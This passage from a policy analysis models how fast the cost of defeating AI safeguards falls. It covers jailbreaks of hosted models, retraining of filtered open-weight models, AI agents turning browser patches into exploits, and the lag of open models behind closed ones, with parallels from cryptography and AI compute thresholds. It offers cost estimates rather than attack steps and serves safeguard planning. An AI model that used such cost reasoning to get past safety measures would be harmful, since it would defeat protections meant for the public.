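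Attackers can also save money by changing supplier. At list prices, a long simulated hacking attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so its cost isn't directly comparable. The shorter tasks allow a fairer comparison: those that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time cost $15.17 per task on Opus 4.6 and $6.12 on GLM-5.2.

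### Distillation and small models

Distillation can cut training costs sharply. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Studies of algorithmic efficiency usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, which exaggerates how much the methods have improved. Leaving it out is correct when estimating attack costs, though, as long as someone else has already paid for the larger model.

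Small models also let attackers use cheaper machines. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected test results for more than 5,000 open models. The model size needed to average 35% across six tests fell about tenfold in a year. A score of 35% is a low bar, since the best model in the collection scored 52%, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests.

Puri then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns, basing the size of each on past cases. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of them. The estimate assumes models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough.

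Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier abilities within a year or less. This is the newest figure for consumer hardware, but it predates the large jumps of 2026 and should be repeated. The best open-weight models are much too big for one such card. Barnett puts their weights at about one terabyte, but notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on just a few. An attacker who can rent a server therefore gets a given ability sooner than one with a gaming computer, perhaps by several months.

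### Skilled labour

To measure how much expert hacking work AI agents can take over, Lyptus Research timed human experts on tasks and found the longest ones that AI models could complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of these tasks, measured by the time human experts needed, rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. Since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months, or grown a little more than fourfold a year.

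The result depends on how much the attacker spends. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's allowance from two million tokens to ten million, its limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Cheaper inference therefore lets an agent do more on a fixed budget and lowers the price of what it could already do.

Some complete pieces of expert work now have a known price. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

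METR (2026) proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human labour gives better value than AI agents. It tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on runs, METR estimated the agents' horizon at between $0 and $3,000. These figures are preliminary and cover one engineering problem, but they suggest that agents will help amateurs before they help well-funded groups.

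*W* is therefore unlikely to fall smoothly. It may stay close to the price of an expert's time until an agent can do the whole job, then drop to the price of the tokens it uses.

### Which rates to multiply

*H* measures operations per dollar and *A* measures operations per result, so their rates of improvement multiply. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 3, the compute cost of a given result falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. Several of the other rates overlap, so they can't be multiplied in this way.

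| Rates | How to combine them | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware and training efficiency | Multiply | Fewer operations, each at a lower price |
| Price of inference and hardware | Use the price of inference alone | It already includes cheaper chips |
| Price of inference and smaller models | Use the price of inference alone | Smaller models are one reason for the lower price |
| Distillation and training efficiency | Multiply only if the efficiency study left out distilled models | Otherwise the study has already counted the saving |
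| Compute and labour | Add the two bills | The attacker has to pay both |

The last row matters most for attacks whose cost is mainly labor. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, of which $4,000 is compute and $6,000 is an expert's time. After a year in which compute gets 4.2 times cheaper and nothing else changes, the attack costs about $6,950. A second year lowers that only to about $6,230. But if an agent can then do the expert's part for $1,000, the total drops to about $1,230. Applying the fall in compute prices to the whole $10,000 would give an estimate of $2,380 after one year, which is far too low, and $570 after two.

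### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

The second method measures the lag between the best hosted model and an open-weight substitute for it, instead of estimating each input separately. The lag already reflects hardware, methods, distillation and how much open developers choose to spend, so a planner shouldn't multiply it by the rates for any of those factors.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on a general index that combines many tests. For each open release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no open model had overtaken it, and a closed model had first reached its level 93 days earlier.

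The 93-day figure measures how dated the best open model is today. The lag at release is better for predicting when a substitute will appear, because it measures how long people had to wait for one. This lag varies a lot. Raschka found 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

The lag in hacking ability is longer. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build working attacks.

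The estimates differ partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Epoch AI had published. Epoch AI's focus on cyber ability probably matters more. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on the cyber index, so open developers have had to make up that jump as well as the ordinary progress. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, which is much closer to Raschka's figure.

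The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shorter lags may understate how far behind open models are.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag implies that closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

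| Measurement | Subject | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months, or 2 at release |

Extending a line through past lags can give a misleading forecast. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) did this with one popular index and found that the lag would disappear on December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin hadn't taken the prediction very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

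A single release can also change the lag sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest at DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. I would plan for a lag of two to seven months, and use a subject-specific figure where one exists. Nobody has shown that the lag for hacking also applies to biology.

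### What large and small spenders gain

Cheaper compute helps large investors as well as attackers. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a fixed capability gets cheaper, and a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys more. They illustrate both with three groups: large investors, secondary companies, and people with little compute. The large investors discover a dangerous capability first. By the time the secondary companies can train a model that has it, the large investors have moved on to something stronger. Eventually individuals can reach the original capability too.

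The example assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups benefit equally from new methods, and that each uses only models it has trained itself. None of these assumptions holds very well. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which widens their lead. Methods that work best at large scale widen it further. Open-weight releases narrow it by giving people with little compute a model they could never have afforded to train.

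The lead is also worth less on tasks where performance can barely improve any further. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers could do almost perfectly by the early 2000s. Further spending gained the leaders almost nothing, and everyone else could catch up. Synthetic speech may be close to this point. Puri cites a study in which people recognised synthetic speech from very small models only about 60% of the time.

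The access effect threatens safeguards that restrict access to a fixed ability. It lowers the cost of retraining an open-weight model whose developers removed dangerous knowledge, and of building a model as capable as one that a company has withheld. It also weakens watermarks, since more people can run an image or voice generator that doesn't add one. Compute thresholds are a partial exception. Cheaper chips let more people train models below a threshold, but a dangerous model that takes more FLOP than the threshold allows can be trained below it only if methods improve.

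The performance effect threatens safeguards whose strength stays the same while the models behind them improve. The largest model a developer can train under a fixed compute threshold becomes more capable every year. Hosted models protected by refusal training and misuse filters also become more capable, so if a jailbreak costs $14,000 both this year and next, an attacker next year gets a more dangerous model for the same price.

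## Calculating the expiry date and the date to start replacing

A planner who has an attack cost, an attacker budget and a yearly rate of decline in the attack cost can calculate the expiry date with one line of algebra. Allowing for sudden breaks and the time it takes to replace the safeguard requires slightly more work.

### The expiry formula

If an attack costs *C* today and gets *f* times cheaper every year, it will cost *C*/*f*^*t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to the attacker budget *B* and solving for *t* gives

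years to expiry = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*f*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce and the attacker has $100,000. The cost has to fall a thousandfold, and ln(1,000) is about 6.91. If it falls 3 times a year, that takes 6.3 years. At 10 times a year it takes 3 years, and at 60 times a year only 1.7. Published estimates of algorithmic progress cover about the same range.

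The expiry date depends much more on how fast the cost falls than on the starting cost, so planners should put any spare time into estimating the rate. If the capability costs $200 million to reproduce, the safeguard expires less than eight months later if the cost falls 3 times a year, and two months later if it falls 60 times a year. But if the cost falls 10 times a year instead of 3, the safeguard expires 3.3 years sooner. The starting cost would have to be about $194 billion to offset that.

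If a part *F* of the cost stays fixed and only the compute bill *X* falls, the time to expiry is ln(*X*/(*B* − *F*)) ÷ ln(*f*). In the earlier example, the attack requires $6,000 of skilled labour and $4,000 of compute, which gets 4.2 times cheaper each year. An attacker with $7,000 has to wait just under a year. An attacker with $5,000 can never afford the attack through cheaper compute alone.

The planner should run the calculation for every known route, including the release of an equal open-weight model, and keep the earliest date.

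It is best to report a range of dates, each with the rate that produces it, so that readers can see what each date assumes. For the $100 million example, with costs measured in December 2026, the date is August 2028 if costs fall by a factor of 60 a year, December 2029 if the factor is 10, and March 2033 if it is 3. Disagreement about *f* therefore moves the date by nearly five years, which a single date would not show. The early dates deserve more weight in planning, because having nothing in place when a replacement comes too late is worse than wasting some money on one that comes too soon.

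### Adding the chance of a sudden break

The formula covers gradual decline but not sudden lapses, such as one in cryptography in July 2026. HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was an entry in a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. A steady tenfold decline each year would have taken almost eight years to reach that point. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the contest on July 29, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked Post Quantum* (2026).

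A simple way to include such events is to use a yearly hazard *h*, the rate at which sudden breaks occur. If *h* is constant, the chance that a safeguard survives *t* years without one is exp(−*ht*). With *h* = 0.3, that chance is 74% after one year, 55% after two and 41% after three.

The table combines this hazard with the earlier example. The last column is the average time the safeguard works, (1 − exp(−*hT*))/*h*, where *T* is the years to expiry given by the formula.

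| Yearly fall in attack cost | Years to expiry without a break | Chance of reaching that date | Average useful life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 15% | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 60% | 1.3 years |

Slowing the decline from tenfold to threefold a year more than doubles the time to expiry but adds only ten months to the average useful life. When *h* is this high, a sudden break usually comes before a distant expiry date.

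A constant *h* also means that a safeguard that has held for two years is as likely to fail next month as a new one. This assumption may be too pessimistic for a design that many people have tried hard to break. But two years of review gave HAWK little protection against a new kind of reviewer.

### Estimating the hazard

The obvious way to estimate *h* is to count sudden breaks in similar safeguards. If there have been *k* breaks over a total of *T* years in use, *h* is about *k*/*T*. If there have been none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/*T* at 95% confidence. For example, if ten open-weight models with the same kind of protection have each gone six months without a break, *T* is five years. *h* could still be as high as 0.6, which would mean a 45% chance of a break within a year. Most AI safeguards are too new for counting to rule out high values of *h*.

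Experts' odds can fill the gap. If an expert gives a probability *p* of a break within *t* years, the matching constant hazard is −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* reports that in April 2015 the cryptographer Michele Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key cryptography at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031. These odds imply a hazard of about 0.014 a year until 2026 and 0.11 a year from 2026 to 2031. Mosca evidently expected the hazard to rise as the machines improved, and a constant *h* fitted to either figure would not show that increase.

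Search effort may be a better unit than calendar time, because people find new attacks by searching, and AI has made searching much cheaper. Suppose people find, on average, one break in a certain type of safeguard for every $100,000 they spend searching. If they spend $30,000 a year, *h* is 0.3. If they spend $300,000 a year, *h* is 3, and the chance that the safeguard lasts a year unbroken is 5%.

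Similar spending can produce very different results against different targets. Anthropic spent about as much on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, as on HAWK, but found only a faster attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Matthew Green (2026) points out that even this attack needs 2^89 operations and is nowhere near practical. A hazard estimated for one kind of safeguard can therefore be badly wrong for another. Anthropic and three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for measuring how well AI models break them. A comparable set of AI safeguards, attacked at several levels of spending, would give planners a much better basis for estimating *h*.

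When nobody can defend an estimate of *h*, the planner can instead calculate how low *h* would have to be for the plan to work. For the planner to be 80% confident that a safeguard will last three years, *h* must be below 0.074, or roughly one break every 13 years. If no one is willing to argue for a figure that low, the plan shouldn't depend on that safeguard alone.

A second safeguard helps if an attacker has to defeat both. Two independent safeguards with *h* = 0.3 leave a 65% chance that at least one still works after three years, compared with 41% for one. But if a single jailbreak gets past both a model's refusal training and its output filter, the two aren't independent, and the second adds very little.

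Cryptographers use the same approach against breaks they can't predict. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released a new quantum attack on the standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, so it threatens nobody yet. A panel of cryptographers still advised organisations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). ML-KEM, one of the standards the attack targets, protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm.

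### Mosca's inequality

An expiry date is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still where secrets have to last. The usual statement of the rule is that migration is already late if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

where *X* is how long the data must stay secret, *Y* is how long the migration will take and *Z* is the time until someone can break the encryption.

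*X* belongs in the sum because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Suppose a hospital must keep records private for 10 years, needs 5 years to change its systems, and expects such a computer in 12 years. It will still be sending records under the old encryption in year 5, and those must stay secret until year 15. The hospital should therefore have started the change three years ago, even though its encryption is still unbroken.

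*Y* is easy to underestimate. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* notes that a company can patch a bug or remove malware once it finds the problem, but replacing a cryptographic foundation generally takes years. If the encryption is broken before a substitute is ready, there is no quick fix.

### Adapting the inequality to AI

Hosted models are simpler because the developer can change the safeguard for every user at once. Nothing has to stay protected under the old safeguard, so *X* is close to zero and the start date is the expiry date minus the lead time *Y*.

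Released weights are like recorded messages in that anyone can download a model now and attack it in three years with the methods and prices of that time. *X* becomes the period for which the blocked capability would still be harmful, and *Y* the time needed to build a better safeguard for later models. If the developer keeps releasing models under the old safeguard in the meantime, the last of them comes out after *Y* years, and its safeguard must hold for another *X* years. The date to start replacing the safeguard is therefore *X* + *Y* years before the expiry date.

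The next table gives these dates for an attack cost a thousand times the attacker's budget, a lead time of 18 months and, for open weights, two years of required protection. Only the ratio of cost to budget matters, so the dates are the same for a $100 million attack cost and a $100,000 budget as for a $1 million attack cost and a $1,000 budget.

| Yearly fall in attack cost | Expiry date | Start date for a hosted model | Start date for open weights |
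| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | March 2033 | September 2031 | September 2029 |
| 10 times | December 2029 | June 2028 | June 2026 |
| 60 times | August 2028 | February 2027 | February 2025 |

As of December 2026, two of the three dates for open weights have already passed. A developer in that position can pause releases until the better safeguard is ready, which removes *Y* from the sum. Pausing doesn't protect copies already in circulation, for which the only remaining variable is *X*, and other people control it. Defenders can reduce *X* by making good use of the adaptation buffer, because the capability then becomes less harmful, whereas a hospital can't shorten the time its medical records need to stay private.

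The inequality treats *Z* as known. With a hazard of 0.3, a safeguard that must last *X* + *Y* = 3.5 years has only a 35% chance of avoiding a sudden break in that time, even if the trend in costs is perfectly favourable.

### DES and the key-length forecasts

Cryptographers have been forecasting attack costs for half a century, so their record is a fair test of the method. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. It has a 56-bit key, so an attacker can find the key by trying all 2^56 possibilities. Mathematicians later found shortcuts, but these needed so much known text that trying every key remained the practical attack. The security of DES therefore declined gradually, almost entirely because computing became cheaper.

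| Year | Machine | Price | Average time to find a key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design, never built | $20 million | About half a day |
| 1993 | Wiener's design, never built | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
| 1998 | The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Deep Crack | Under $250,000 | About 4.5 days |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA, from two German universities | About $10,000 | About 9 days |

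Allowing for the slower search, the cost of finding a key fell by a factor of about 12.5 between the two machines that people built, or about 1.4 a year. Someone who started from Deep Crack in 1998 and assumed that the cost would halve every 18 months, a common rule for computing at the time, would have expected COPACOBANA's performance in 2004. That forecast would have been two years early over an eight-year span, which is good enough for planning.

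The paper designs were much less reliable. Wiener's would have been about eight times as cost-effective as the machine built five years later. Either Wiener was too optimistic or the machine, a first attempt on a small budget, was inefficient. Both are common. A calculated expiry date marks when an attack becomes affordable on paper, and a public demonstration may come years later. NIST opened a contest for a successor to DES in 1997, a year before Deep Crack. It adopted the winner, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, so DES remained an official standard for seven years after a charity had shown how cheaply it could be broken.

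Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul turned this kind of reasoning into a general forecast in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They assumed that DES had been adequate until 1982, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The expiry formula should also account for budget growth by dividing by ln(*f* × *g*) instead of ln(*f*), where *g* is the factor by which budgets grow each year. Lenstra and Verheul's two rates together multiply the computing power attackers can buy by about 1.7 a year, so a cipher's key needs roughly one extra bit every 16 months to stay equally safe.

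For RSA, a public-key system that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, they also assumed that factoring methods would become twice as effective every 18 months. By their estimate, 1,024-bit RSA keys stopped being adequate in about 2002. This forecast was cautious, since the public factoring record was still only 829 bits in February 2020, although a rich and secretive attacker could have been ahead of it. People who followed the advice changed their keys earlier than they had to, but lost little except some speed.

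### SHA-1, where a new attack overtook the forecast

SHA-1, a hash function published in 1995, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It fails when someone can produce a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint, because a signature on one is then valid for the other. Finding a collision by brute force should take about 2^80 operations. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, that much work provides adequate security until 2013.

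In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on SHA-1 that needed 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force. With attack costs expected to fall by a factor of 1.7 a year, a reduction that large would have taken 14 years. Before the announcement, SHA-1 had eight years left. By the same formula, 2^69 operations had stopped being adequate in 1999, so SHA-1 was already six years past its expiry date.

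Later forecasts had the same problem. In 2012 Bruce Schneier published Jesse Walker's estimate that a SHA-1 collision would cost $2.77 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, when Schneier expected that organised criminals could afford one. In October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin found that graphics chips and better methods had already cut the price to between $75,000 and $120,000, a range Walker's trend line doesn't reach until around 2019. A team from the Dutch research institute CWI and Google produced the first actual collision in February 2017.

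NIST had published SHA-1's replacement, a stronger family of hash functions called SHA-2, before the 2005 attack. In 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures by the end of 2010, a deadline it later moved to 2013. In December 2022 it set the end of 2030 as the deadline for removing SHA-1 altogether, 25 years after the attack that should have ended its use. A planner who counts only the time needed to invent a successor will set *Y* far too low.

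### NIST's post-quantum deadlines

Governments, with Mosca's reasoning in mind, have set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to resist quantum computers) before the older algorithms are broken. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Its draft timetable that November proposed to deprecate the older public-key algorithms after 2030, meaning agencies could still use them at their own risk, and to disallow them after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026).

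The draft would have deprecated only the weaker class of keys, which includes 2,048-bit RSA, in 2030 (Entrust, *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Cooper et al., 2026), came out on October 27, 2026. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at every approved key size after 2030. The change makes sense because longer keys, the standard defense against faster ordinary computers, do little to stop a quantum computer.

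Sensitive systems have earlier deadlines. Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for establishing secret keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. This order follows from Mosca's inequality, since an attacker can record a key exchange now and decrypt the conversation later, whereas forging most signatures is useful only while people still accept them.

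Past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to the NIST roadmap described in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026). A transition that began with the 2024 standards would finish between 2034 and 2044, so even the 2035 deadline assumes one near the fast end of the range. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST says the federal dates "leave little margin" and that companies such as Microsoft have warned that a capable quantum computer could arrive within five years. If one arrives in five years, an agency that must keep a secret for ten years and finishes migrating at the end of 2030 has *X* + *Y* = 14 and *Z* = 5, so it should have started nine years ago.

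Preparation is also behind. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that, in an October audit, none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. Many lacked basics such as an inventory of where they use cryptography.

### What AI safeguards lack

The method's record in cryptography makes it look more reliable than it is for AI safeguards, because the best cryptography rests on hard problems that people have studied for decades. For many schemes, designers can prove that breaking them requires solving a particular mathematical problem, and they can then track progress on that problem. AI safeguards have no comparable basis. No one has shown that getting past a model's refusals, or retraining a filtered model, requires an attacker to do anything hard, and tamper resistance comes with no guarantee.

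Green argues that too few people have worked on cryptography's hard problems, including old ones such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. A scheme can also fail even if the problem it relies on is hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, and each failure was one level above the assumption that the construction relied on. If schemes with proofs can fail this way, *h* should probably be higher for a safeguard supported only by a record of failed attacks.

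Cryptographers can also add a very large safety margin easily by lengthening a cipher's key. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate, the 72 extra bits in a 128-bit AES key, compared with a DES key, add 94 years of protection. AI developers have no comparable way to extend a safeguard's life. Even the fortyfold increase in expert effort that AISI measured would last only 19 months if that effort became ten times cheaper each year.

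A cryptographic break is also easy to recognise. Designers publish small challenge versions of their schemes, and a recovered key either works or doesn't, so anyone can see how far attacks have progressed. But whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on which questions the testers ask and what pass mark they choose, so two competent teams could estimate expiry dates a year apart for the same safeguard.

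The comparison favours AI in one respect, lead time. If the developer of a hosted model can repair a break in a week, a hazard of 0.3 per year leaves the model unprotected for about two days a year on average. For a model with released weights, the same hazard gives a 78% chance of a permanent break within five years.

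## Compute thresholds in AI law

A training-compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which a law or regulation gives a model's developer extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks or reporting serious incidents. Legislators use it as a proxy for danger, which they can't measure directly. Over time, ordinary models end up above the threshold and dangerous ones below it, and raising or lowering it to fix one problem makes the other worse.

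### Why legislators count operations

Testers can examine a model's abilities only after training. Developers know much earlier roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a recital of the EU AI Act that relies on the fact that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer should therefore know before a model is finished that it will cross the compute threshold.

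Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

A compute threshold also spares small developers. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A university group with $1 million to spend would have known, without a lawyer or a safety test, that it was far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

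Compute thresholds are useful only because a model's training compute is related to its ability. When Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their test scores alone, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It compared models with similarly efficient training methods, but a law has to work for models trained many years apart.

### The rules in force

| Law | Threshold | What else decides the duties | How the number can change |
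| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate smaller models | The Commission must amend it when necessary |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | A state department recommends updates each year |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | A similar revenue test | A state oversight office reports each year |

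Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the EU is using a fixed number to identify a group of models that changes as the most advanced models improve.

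The same article obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period. Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the number automatically. It also sets no deadline for adjusting it.

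California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, which only the legislature can change.

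New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 figure, plus a minimum training cost of $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

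Two federal thresholds in the United States were dropped before they had time to become outdated. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden's AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models' weights needed export controls, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

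### Too many models above the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. They first projected that the total compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They then assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, including the largest model's share of each year's training compute.

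The first two forecast columns count all models released by the end of each year, and the last counts only that year's releases. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
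| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

On the median forecast, the number of models crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP each year rises from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028. If a regulator had enough staff to supervise 100 models, the cumulative total would exceed its capacity during 2027 on the median forecast and during 2026 on the highest. The real workload would be lighter, since these totals include models that developers have withdrawn and models never sold in Europe. But they leave out companies that modify somebody else's model and may take on duties of their own.

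Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 through 2023, and every real count fell within their 90% intervals. This was an easy test because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. They also forecast 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. This is slightly better evidence, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

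Published counts of real models differ, partly because they come from different dates. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, 30 by April 2025 and 33 in its latest list, which ends in mid-2025. It could not rule out another 22, so the true figure for mid-2025 was probably between 33 and 55, which fits the forecast for the end of that year.

The counting rules differ too. For its projections, Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But its list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. A regulator who counted every released variant would get a much higher total than either.

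Many of the 33 models are close to the EU's threshold. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, 14 are at or below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, so the estimates could place more than half of these 25 models on the wrong side of the threshold. Outsiders checking compliance don't have the real figures, which the developers know.

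For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for almost the same date is 24. Both forecasts used the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Epoch AI expects more than 200 such models by 2030, so the two American states will have the EU's problem a few years later.

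Training at this scale has become routine for the largest companies. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could train 23 models of GPT-4's size every month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the site could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours.

### Dangerous models below the line

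The opposite failure happens when better methods reduce the compute needed for a worrying ability to below the threshold. The expiry formula gives the time this takes if the compute the ability first needs replaces the attack cost and the threshold replaces the attacker budget.

If an ability first takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the EU's threshold of 10^25 is low enough to cover models with that ability until training needs a tenth as much compute. That would take 2.1 years if methods become three times as efficient each year, one year if they become ten times as efficient, and about seven months at the highest published rate of 60 times. California's threshold of 10^26 leaves no margin, so it would start to miss models with this ability as soon as anyone found a more efficient method.

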